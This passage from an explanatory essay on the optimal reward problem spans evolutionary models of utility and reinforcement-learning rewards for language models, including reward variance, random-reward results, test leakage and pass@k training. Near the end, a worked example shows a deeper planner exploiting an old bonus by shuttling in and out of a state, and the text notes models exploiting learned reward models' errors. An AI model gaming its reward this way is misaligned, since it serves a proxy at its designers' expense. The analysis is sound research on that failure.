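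Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, had proved a result of this kind for an individual that faces repeated gambles with unknown odds. If its utility reflects the expected offspring from each outcome, a rule of thumb leads it to the best choice without its forming any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that leads to the best choice whatever the odds must work as if it used that utility function.

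This explains why an animal should have a utility function, but not why the function should reward food when the animal could count its offspring instead. Robson and Robalino's answer is that offspring are too few to learn from. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal sees one result from each, commits to the option that did better, and picks at random if they tie. It chooses A with probability

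$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An animal born with a preference for A always chooses it and averages 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for one that experiments. If the two types start equally common, the first will be twice as common as the second after ten generations. More trials would reduce the mistakes, but in a stable population an asexual parent has only one surviving offspring on average.

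### Misjudging the odds

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, studied an agent that has some understanding, though a faulty one, of how its actions affect its fitness. The agent makes a single decision, such as whether to eat food that a rival is guarding. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it refuses. It receives a noisy signal of each probability and uses the same rule to convert each signal into an estimate, p̂ or q̂.

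Success gives a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. Eating also gives a utility of b, whatever happens afterwards, so the agent eats if

$$\hat p + b > \hat q.$$

An agent with b = 0 cares only about fitness. An agent with a positive b also likes eating for its own sake.

To find the best b, consider an agent that is exactly undecided, so that p̂ − q̂ = −b. Raising b slightly changes only decisions close to this point, turning refusals into meals. That improves fitness if p is higher than q on average in those cases, and reduces it if p is lower. The best b is therefore the one at which

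$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p - q \;\big|\; \hat p - \hat q = -b\,\big] = 0.$$

(Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true difference never falls, on average, as the estimated difference rises.)

If the agent interprets its signals correctly, the true difference averages zero whenever the estimated difference is zero, so b = 0 meets the condition. The agent will still make mistakes when its signals are misleading, but a liking for food can't prevent them, because it can only make the agent eat when its best estimate is against eating. An agent that fully understands the causes and probabilities should therefore care only about fitness.

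In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but q̂ is a random number between 0 and 1 that carries no information. An undecided agent has p = q̂ − b. Since q̂ can't exceed 1, p then lies between 0 and 1 − b, and its average is (1 − b)/2. Setting this average equal to the true q, 1/3, gives b = 1/3.

The chance of survival can be averaged over all the values of p and q̂, both for this agent and for one that knows q:

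| | No utility for eating | Utility of 1/3 for eating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that guesses q at random | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| Agent that knows q is 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.500 |

The taste for food helps the first agent because that agent had been refusing too many good meals, but it harms the second, which now eats every time, however dangerous the food is.

In the model, selection can't avoid this problem by improving the agent's beliefs, because the agent has only one rule for reading signals. When b = 0, any rule that gives a higher estimate for a higher signal leads the agent to eat if the signal for p is the higher of the two. Separate rules for the two signals would solve the problem, so the argument depends on the assumption that such tailoring is limited. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption by comparing the changes that mutation would have to produce. A slightly stronger taste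 for carrots is a small change that selection can act on however complicated the benefits of carrots are, while building knowledge of vitamin A and its effects into a brain would take far more trial and error.

The same reasoning explains which actions should carry utility. An animal needs to like sex if it can't judge how much sex contributes to its fitness. If it also knows that courtship leads to sex, it doesn't need to like courtship for its own sake.

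The size of the utility is harder to guess, because it corrects the agent's error only in close decisions. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 + 0.5d when the agent estimates it as d. If d is typically 0.6, the true advantage is 0.4, so the agent usually overrates eating. Yet the true advantage reaches zero only at d = −0.2, so the best utility b is 0.2, which pushes the agent to eat even more. With less informative estimates, where the true advantage averaged 0.1 + 0.1d, the best b would be 1, enough to override any belief the agent could hold. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people can't stop themselves blinking for more than a few seconds because they're unlikely ever to have reliable evidence that stopping would be a good idea.

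### Snakes, mushrooms and steak

Many people fear snakes even when told that a particular snake is harmless, but few fear mushrooms. Samuelson and Swinkels attribute the difference to how easily an animal can discover that it is wrong. Suppose each trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise has no noticeable effect, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill.

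Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once. But someone who wrongly believes the mushroom is safe will almost certainly fall ill, survive and stop eating it, whereas someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning and keeps crossing it. After 1,000 crossings, the chance of having died is 63%. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists whatever the individual believes, and allow more experimenting with mushrooms.

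A utility function can even depend on options the agent doesn't take. Suppose a hunter has to judge one day whether to go out for meat, and another day whether to eat a steak in front of him. Both decisions involve the same taste for steak, but his judgement may be more useful for one than for the other. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, accepting has the same average chance of success in two situations, but the chance varies more in the first. Information about that chance is therefore more valuable in the first situation, and the best utility for accepting is 1/8 there, compared with 3/8 in the second.

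Selection could produce both numbers by giving the agent a single taste for steak worth 1/8 and a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten. The agent would then feel tempted, and might avoid places that serve steak even if it knew it would resist. The uneaten steak does not itself affect fitness, but it enters the utility function because its presence indicates how far the agent's judgement can be trusted.

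### Limits on feeling

The agents so far can compare any two utilities exactly. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a paper published in its final form in 2007, drop this assumption. Their agent is a hunter-gatherer who chooses how to search for fruit, finds an amount y, and then feels happiness H(y). It tries to choose the action with the highest expected happiness, under two limits:

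- H(y) must lie between 0 and 1, because a brain can produce only so much pleasure or pain.
- The agent can't rank two actions if their expected happiness differs by ε or less.

The bounds on happiness and the agent's limited ability to detect differences in it are a problem only in combination. If happiness had no bounds, H could be steep enough to make every difference noticeable, and a shallow H would be enough for an agent that could detect any difference. With both limits, making H steeper in one range leaves less of the happiness scale for the rest.

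To see where the slope should go, compare the best action with a slightly worse one. Each has a bell-shaped curve, f, showing how likely it is to produce each amount of fruit. The difference in expected happiness is

$$\int H(y)\,\big[f_{\text{best}}(y) - f_{\text{worse}}(y)\big]\,dy.$$

This is largest if H is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The two curves cross once, between their peaks, so the best H jumps from 0 to 1 at that crossing. As ε shrinks, the agent can rule out actions ever closer to the best one, and the jump moves to the amount the best action produces on average.

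Suppose the best action yields 10 pieces of fruit on average and a worse one yields 9, with both yields normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 pieces, the two actions differ in expected happiness by only 0.05. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 pieces, their expected happiness is 0.69 and 0.31. An agent that can't detect differences in expected happiness smaller than ε = 0.1 can tell the actions apart only with the second function, although both functions rank them correctly.

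The sudden jump comes from simplifying assumptions. Rayo and Becker show that if strong feelings in either direction harm the body, the best function can be a smooth S-shaped curve that is still steepest at the expected amount.

### Habits and neighbours

Now suppose a good season raises the two averages to 15 and 14. If the jump stays at 9.5, both actions almost guarantee happiness, and their scores differ by less than four in a million. The jump has to move to about 14.5 to guide the agent. A harvest of 12, which would have made the agent happy before, now makes it unhappy.

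Rayo and Becker call the position of the jump the *reference point*, and argue that it should use whatever information best predicts the harvest. If good and bad conditions persist, the agent's last harvest is a good guide, so the agent gets used to what it has. If neighbours share the same weather, their harvests are a good guide, so the agent compares itself with them. When both apply, the reference point in their simplest case is

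$$\hat y_t = y_{t-1} + \bar y_t - \bar y_{t-1},$$

where y is the agent's own harvest, ȳ is the average of its neighbours' and t is the current period. Suppose everyone has been finding 10 pieces, and then the neighbours start finding 15 while the agent still finds 10. Its reference point rises to 10 + 15 − 10 = 15, and it is unhappy. In the next period the reference point is 10 + 15 − 15 = 10 again, so the agent has got used to being poorer than its neighbours.

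Fitness in this model depends only on the agent's own harvest. The agent gains nothing by beating its neighbours, unlike in theories where utilities benefit an agent because rivals can see them. Its happiness is also a poor measure of its fitness. If the agent always acts as well as it can, its harvest differs from the reference point only by luck, so its average happiness is the same in rich periods and poor ones.

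Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, tested habituation and comparison as rewards for reinforcement learning agents in small simulated worlds. They added two terms to the task reward, one that compared it with what the agent had learned to expect and one that compared it with a standard the agent aspired to. Agents with these terms were less "happy", as measured by their own reward, but learned faster and did better on the task in a wide range of environments.

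Comparison helped by making familiar options disappointing, which encouraged the agents to explore. Expectations helped most where task rewards were rare or changed over time. The same terms did harm when comparison was unchecked, or when the agents had too many similar options and kept looking for something better. The experiment supports Rayo and Becker's conclusion more than their explanation, because the simulated agents benefited from exploring more, whereas Rayo and Becker's agent benefits from being able to distinguish close alternatives.

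### Matching utility to common choices

*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) proposes a related model that allows for a wide range of options. In this model, utility adapts to circumstances because perception is limited. The agent assigns each option to one of a few bands of value and chooses at random between options in the same band. It can make finer distinctions where the bands are narrow, so utility is steep there.

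Robson placed the boundaries to minimise the number of mistakes. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, placed them to minimise the fitness lost through mistakes. According to *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022), the density of boundaries should be proportional to f under Robson's criterion and to f^(2/3) under Netzer's, where f measures how common options of each value are.

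The exponents come from a short calculation. If a band of width w is narrow enough for f to be roughly constant across it, two random options both fall into it with probability (fw)², and the agent then picks the worse one half the time. There are 1/w bands per unit of value, so the rate of mistakes per unit is f²w/2. Two options in the same band differ in value by w/3 on average, so the fitness lost per unit is f²w²/6.

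Let m = 1/w be the density of boundaries. The total number of boundaries is fixed, so in the best arrangement, moving one from any region to another gains nothing. This requires f²/m² to be the same everywhere if the aim is to avoid mistakes, and f²/m³ to be the same everywhere if the aim is to avoid lost fitness. Solving for m gives

$$m \propto f \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \propto f^{2/3}.$$

If options of one value are eight times as common as options of another, utility should be eight times as steep at the more common value under Robson's criterion and four times as steep under Netzer's. Netzer's criterion gives more weight to rare options because their bands are wide, so a mistake among them tends to lose more fitness.

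Rayo and Becker did not propose a mechanism that would move the steep part during an animal's life, but Robson and colleagues describe a simple one. Whenever an option falls into a band, the boundaries on either side of it move slightly closer together. Bands where options are common therefore narrow until an option is equally likely to fall into any band, which is Robson's arrangement. If each boundary moves only with a probability equal to the square root of the band's width, the result is close to Netzer's arrangement. The agent doesn't need to know how common the options are.

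### Expecting more than one will feel

Habituation creates a problem for an agent that plans ahead. If a large harvest today raises the standard for tomorrow, the agent can make itself happier tomorrow by gathering less now. Rayo and Becker note that the agent won't do this if it doesn't know that it habituates.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that selection may favour this lack of foresight. Their agent makes one choice in each of two periods, and its fitness depends on both choices. Its utility is again bounded, and it can't distinguish close alternatives. To choose well in the second period, it needs the steep part of its utility to move to the outcomes that are likely after the first.

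Suppose a good first choice leads to an expected total fitness of 16 and a bad one to 12. After either choice, the agent's utility adjusts to rise steeply around the total it now expects, and its average happiness is about the same. An agent that foresaw this adjustment would see little reason to make the good choice. But an agent will make the good choice if it judges its options by an unadjusted utility that is steep between 12 and 16. Robson and Samuelson call the utility that guides the first choice *decision utility* and the later, adjusted utility *experienced utility*.

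Robson and Samuelson relate this to a finding by the psychologists Schkade and Kahneman. People expect to be much happier if they move to California, but Californians are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists usually treat such forecasts as errors, and some conclude that people should learn to predict their feelings better. If Robson and Samuelson are right, better forecasts could have reduced fitness in the environment where the bias evolved. That wouldn't make the bias good for people now, since they may care more about happiness than fitness.

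### Objections

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher and economist Jack Vromen objects to the invented histories behind these models. He points out that Robson gives no evidence that human ancestors ever faced anything like his repeated gambles. The mathematics is rigorous, but the problem it addresses may never have influenced human evolution. The same objection could be made to models in which an agent makes one decision in its life.

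One could reply that the gambles only stand for a general condition. Robson and Samuelson emphasise that the actions that lead to food or status change faster than selection can follow, while the value of food and status is more stable. That is plausible, but it supports many different models. Liking food for its own sake could compensate for faulty beliefs, as Samuelson and Swinkels propose, or for having too few offspring to learn from, as Robson and Robalino propose, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the fact that people enjoy food.

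Robson and Robalino also defend the approach by its predictions. Their model of adaptive utility predicts that people will prefer rising consumption and get used to higher incomes. Both patterns were already known, so they are weak tests. A related theory of risk provides a better test. It predicts that people should dislike a risk more when everyone shares the same outcome than when each person's outcome is independent. Robson and Robalino say this was a new hypothesis, and Oprea and Robalino found the difference in experiments in 2024. But that prediction comes from a model of population growth, so it doesn't confirm the accounts of why utility differs from fitness.

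Another objection is that evolution may not find the best utility function. Vromen mentions a long dispute over this but grants the point for the sake of argument. Robson and colleagues acknowledge that genetics can prevent the best type from winning, but adopt the working assumption that it wins anyway, which biologists call the *phenotypic gambit*. Samuelson and Swinkels offer a more specific defence, a model in which fitness has a single peak as the taste for an action varies, so a series of small mutations can reach that peak.

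Robson and Samuelson add that evolution doesn't literally solve a maximisation problem. They expect the fittest utility function to take over if mutation produces enough variety and a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. The second condition fails when the best behaviour depends on what others do, as it did for the competing families that Abrantes and colleagues simulated. Selection may also be too weak to fix every part of the utility function, as the reward for poisonous food in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations suggests.

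A utility function that was once optimal may not suit modern life. Rayo and Becker accept that their theory applies only as far as people still have the traits of their hunter-gatherer ancestors. Samuelson and Swinkels agree that some desires are out of date, such as the urge to put on fat before winter. But in their model, temptation and inner conflict would have been useful to those ancestors too, so they deny that these are merely signs of a changed environment.

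They also ask how much weight people should give such desires when the desires conflict with their own reasoning. A strong urge suggests either that the action usually improved ancestors' fitness or that they usually judged it poorly. So a pregnant woman who craves a food, or is repelled by one, has some evidence about what is good for the fetus, even if she doesn't know why. The urge to overeat deserves less weight now that famine is much less likely. And a person who doesn't care about leaving more descendants needn't follow a desire just because it once helped ancestors do so.

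## Training rewards for language models that differ from the score being sought

Developers of language models also train a model on a reward that differs from the score they judge it by. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, the answer is given a reward, and a policy gradient method makes answers with high rewards more likely.

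The reward often comes from a *learned reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It scores the language model's answers during training, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

For mathematics and code, developers can use an *automatically checked reward*. The reward is usually 1 if a program finds that the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training on this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

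A learned reward model differs from the designer's objective because nobody can write that objective down, and developers normally try to keep the difference small. In the optimal reward problem, the designer knows the objective but deliberately gives the learner a different reward to help it learn. Some recent results suggest that this can help language models too, but other results that look similar have a different cause.

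### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Developers mostly rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a second property matters as much. *Reward variance* measures how far apart the rewards are for the answers that the language model currently tends to give:

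$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here π is the language model, x is the prompt, and y and y′ are two independent answers to it.

Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. The variance of the reward is 0.25 if the rewards are 1 and 0, but 0.000025 if they are 0.51 and 0.50. Both reward functions rank the answers perfectly, but a policy gradient method strengthens an answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, so the second reward function pushes the model towards the good answer 100 times more weakly.

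Multiplying the second set of rewards by 100 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward functions on the same scale before comparing them. A reward function can still have low variance if it uses most of that scale on answers the model hardly ever gives, such as gibberish. Rayo and Becker's hunter-gatherer has the same problem, since a limited range of happiness is useful only if happiness changes sharply between likely harvests.

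Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial average reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the training reward and the designer's objective. In a simplified setting that treats every answer separately, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate reward only has to single out one good answer that the model already gives occasionally.

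They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. A strong existing reward model stood in for human judgement, so they could calculate the objective exactly. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. They also made a version of the objective that kept its rankings but shrank the differences between answers. Four of the seven rewards show the range:

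| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| The objective | 0.256 | 100% |
| The objective with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Pythia learned much more slowly from the objective with smaller differences than from less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the objective faster than training on the objective itself. With longer training, the objective stopped rising sooner under the learned reward models, and could fall as Pythia exploited their errors.

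The best reward also depends on the learner. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and found that the reward model that most improved the objective depended on the starting model. High reward variance alone wasn't enough, since the reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every starting model but was too inaccurate for gains in its own reward to carry over to the objective.

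This is a case of the optimal reward problem. The learner can improve only in small steps from answers it already gives, and the number of steps is limited. A reward that clearly separates those answers makes up for these limits, and its advantage shrinks when the learner has more time. A larger learning rate might also partly make up for them.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, report a stranger result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. The gains after 300 training steps were:

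| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

Random or wrong rewards nearly always failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families, and often made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen's training data was collected. Rewards other than the correct one changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

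Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to Qwen's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. It did this in 65% of them, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models.

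Random rewards favour no answer on average, so it isn't obvious how they could strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, which limits how much one round of training can change each token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never stops that token from rising. Chance updates can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

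Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, Qwen often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its total effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of ordinary updates. Clipping could still matter, though, because a small bias can add up over many steps, while random updates tend to cancel out.

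Wu and colleagues explain most of the gain more simply, arguing that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. On a newer test, it completed none of the problems. The standard chat format had also lowered the untrained model's score, so part of the measured gain made up for that loss.

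Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked into Qwen's training data. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The "correct" reward was itself modified. The answers had many decimal places, so Qwen would almost never have matched them exactly, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. For example, if the answer is 100, a response of 99.5 gets a reward of about 0.75. Partial credit does make up for a limit of the learner, which can't learn from a reward it never receives.

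Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. They found a group of middle layers that triggers recall. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers could raise or lower the gain on leaked problems. On a test without leaks, the small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to format its solutions and use abilities it already had.

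But leakage can't explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of an OLMo model on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions on the same answers and random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had just started a further stage with more task-focused text.

| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final score |
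| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

In another test, the questions were strings of random tokens. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when an instruction to solve a maths problem was kept, but no run got above 23% without it.

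The best runs show large gains, but the average gain is much smaller. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but picking the best of 16 runs by test score adds that information. This selection acts as an outer loop that tries 16 random changes and keeps the best one.

Random rewards can sometimes bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses, even on problems it hasn't seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of imperfect rewards, treats how this happens as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

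Random rewards still don't solve the optimal reward problem, because they weren't matched to any limit of the learner and they all did worse on MATH-500 than the correct reward. One side experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to the theory. A version of OLMo wrote Python in 98% of its answers but was right only 21% of the time when it did, compared with 40% otherwise. Rewarding boxed answers lowered its score, but rewarding boxed answers without Python raised it by 8.9 points. Like the penalty that kept Sorg's agent out of the dark room, this reward steered the learner away from something it did badly.

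The random-reward result also suggests that when a new training reward raises a model's score, almost any other reward might have done the same. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random or wrong rewards as a control and testing on several model families.

### Paying for one success in k attempts

A user usually wants the model's first answer to be right. The score for this is *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

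Training on pass@k instead of pass@1 directs learning towards hard questions. A small increase in p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 8, this factor is 5.6 for a question the model gets right 5% of the time, but only 0.06 for one it gets right half the time. With pass@1 it is always 1. Training on pass@k also encourages the model to try different approaches instead of repeating its most likely one.

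Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, divided a model's answers into groups of k and gave every answer the reward of the best one in its group. They then calculated the average over all possible groups, which removes the luck of the division. After this training, they trained some models further on pass@1. The table gives pass@1 scores on a set of logic and number puzzles:

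| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Pass@1 | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 44.5% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% | 46.8% |

For the smaller model, training on pass@k gave a better pass@1 score than training on pass@1. Adding a second stage of pass@1 training then raised the score much further, though a large part of that gain came from one category of puzzle, where the score was 96.9% instead of 1.2%. The second stage may also have helped by adding more training, but pass@1 scores had levelled off when the researchers trained on pass@1 alone. The larger model gained only 1.6 points from the two-stage method.

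This method rewards wrong answers that share a group with a right one, so the gain might have been another effect of noisy rewards. Chen, Qin and colleagues tested this by rewarding 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers at random. The larger the share, the more performance fell.

Rewarding pass@k probably makes up for the small number of answers the model samples in training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples 16 answers, there is an 85% chance that none of them is right. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct solutions can disappear in this way before training has reinforced them. Rewarding pass@k can't reinforce a solution that is never sampled, but it keeps the answers varied, which gives rare solutions more time to appear.

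Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, start with a high k and lower it during training. This raised both pass@1 and pass@k, and made progress on hard problems where training on pass@1 had stalled. The reward approaches the designer's objective as the learner improves, as it does with an exploration bonus that shrinks over time.

Training on pass@k can also lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that all questions share the same network, so changes that help with hard questions can harm performance on others. Conversely, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model with specialised solution strategies, that any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some question.

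Of the language-model results, the gain from pass@k training fits the theory best, because the designer knows the objective, the learner has an identifiable limit, and the different reward helped the weaker model far more than the stronger one. But that last comparison covers only two models from one family, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

### Rewards tuned on a validation score

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) applies the outer loop from the robot experiments to language models. A *proposer* generates reward functions, and the system trains a separate model on each. The system also trains the proposer, using those models' scores on held-out validation problems as its reward.

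The researchers tested this on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on two sets of mathematics problems. The trained models' average scores rose as the search went on, and the proposer found better reward functions than random search did. Scores on separate test problems also rose, so the gains were not merely the result of fitting peculiarities of the validation set.

Outside language models, *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes a reward in the same way, using environments in which the agent hasn't trained. The agent's limitation is clear there, because it trains in only a few environments and has to cope with others. It is less clear what limitation the learned rewards make up for in the language-model experiments. On the mathematics problems, the proposer came to rely mainly on whether the final answer was correct, so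 its reward was close to the designer's objective.

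## Whether the best reward approaches the designer's objective as agents grow more capable

Training on pass@k helped the weaker language model much more than the stronger one, and the worm-eating planners gained nothing from a bonus once they could look eight steps ahead. Both results fit a 2010 claim that a designer can gain less from giving an agent a reward other than the objective as the agent becomes more capable. The argument for this claim is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

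### The argument

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that a limited agent with the best reward would perform as well as an unlimited agent with the best reward. That can't be true in general. Even with the best reward they found, their agent that couldn't see the worm ate less than the one that tracked where the worm could be. They argued that an unlimited agent can already maximise the objective, so it doesn't need another reward. This supports only the claim in Sorg's thesis that an unlimited agent does equally well with the objective and with the best reward.

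The proof is short. Let V_max be the highest expected score that any behaviour can achieve in the environment. A reward affects the score only through the agent's behaviour, so V(R\*) can't exceed V_max, and therefore

$$V(R^*) - V(R_O) \;\le\; V_{\max} - V(R_O).$$

The left side is the designer's gain from the best reward, and the right side is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score when it uses the objective as its reward. In the two-state example, the depth-1 planner scores 0.5 with the objective and the best possible score is 2.0, so no reward can add more than 1.5, which is what the bonus adds. The depth-2 planner already scores 2.0, so no other reward can raise its score. If a nearly perfect agent falls short by 0.01, a different reward can add at most 0.01.

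### What the argument leaves open

The inequality is about scores and doesn't imply that the optimal reward comes to resemble the objective. For a perfect agent, the objective is one of the optimal rewards, usually among many. In the two-state example, a planner that plans to the end of the episode will go and then finish under any bonus between −1.5 and 1 for entering M. A search over rewards could therefore settle on a bonus of 0.9 instead of 0, since both lead to the same behavior and the same score.

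Being "unlimited" also requires more than a fast computer. Sorg's set of all possible agents contains every rule for choosing actions from past experience. If the food is always in the same place, one of these rules goes straight there from the first step, without the agent having to learn the way. More computation doesn't necessarily bring a real agent closer to this. The agent that couldn't see the worm did badly when its reward was the designer's objective, even though its planning depth was effectively unlimited. More computation wouldn't have helped the forager described by Samuelson and Swinkels either, because one of its two estimates was a random number.

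An agent with a perfect model and unlimited planning depth can still fall short if it discounts rewards and the designer doesn't. Suppose the planner in the two-state example has γ = 0.3. Going and then finishing is worth −0.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.25, less than the 0.5 for taking, so the agent chooses to take however far ahead it looks. With the bonus of 2, going is worth 2.25, so the agent goes and the designer gets 2.0. This agent doesn't go back for a second bonus either, since from M that plan is worth only 0.175, compared with 2.5 for finishing.

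The gain from using the best reward instead of the designer's objective doesn't have to shrink steadily as agents grow more capable. The weakest agents have the most room to improve, but they may be unable to use any reward, so in the planning-depth experiment the gain rose before it fell. In Fish-or-Bait, the gain grew with the agent's lifetime over much of the range tested. It rose sharply once the agent had enough time to profit from learning to fish, and the agent with the shifted objective did worse than the agent with the best reward at every horizon Sorg tested.

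### Giving an old reward to a stronger agent

The argument assumes that the designer chooses a new reward for each agent. If the designer improves the agent and keeps the old reward, the score can fall.

This happens in the two-state example with the bonus of 2. From M, a planner of depth 3 can compare finishing now, for 2.5, with going back, entering M again and then finishing:

$$-0.5 + (-0.5 + 2) + 2.5 = 3.5$$

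It therefore goes back. It faces the same choice every time it reaches M, until only one step remains and it finishes. In ten steps it enters M five times, goes back four times and finishes once. The totals are

$$\text{agent: } 5(1.5) + 4(-0.5) + 2.5 = 8.0 \qquad\quad \text{designer: } 10(-0.5) + 3 = -2.0.$$

The direct route would have given the agent 4.0 and the designer 2.0. Planning deeper than three steps doesn't help, because shuttling is the best way to collect this reward.

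| Planning depth | Designer's score with the objective | Designer's score with a bonus of 2 | Bonuses that give the best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Above 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Between −1.5 and 3.5 |
| 3 or more | 2.0 | −2.0 | Between −1.5 and 1 |

The shallowest planner needs a bonus of more than 1 for entering M, and the deepest planners need less than 1, so no single bonus suits them all. A potential, which takes the bonus back when the agent leaves, works at every depth. The bonus can also do much more harm than good. It can add at most 1.5 to the designer's score, but if the episode lasted 100 steps, a deep planner would move in and out of M until the end and score −47.

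A designer who knows the objective can discover this by testing the new agent once. The danger is greater when the designer can't measure the objective, or when the harm comes before anyone checks.

### Means rewarded as ends

Entering M is only a means to the 3 points for finishing, but the bonus rewards it as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how small such a mistake can be and still ruin the result.

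The example has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which has a large reward G, and from there it returns to the waiting state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

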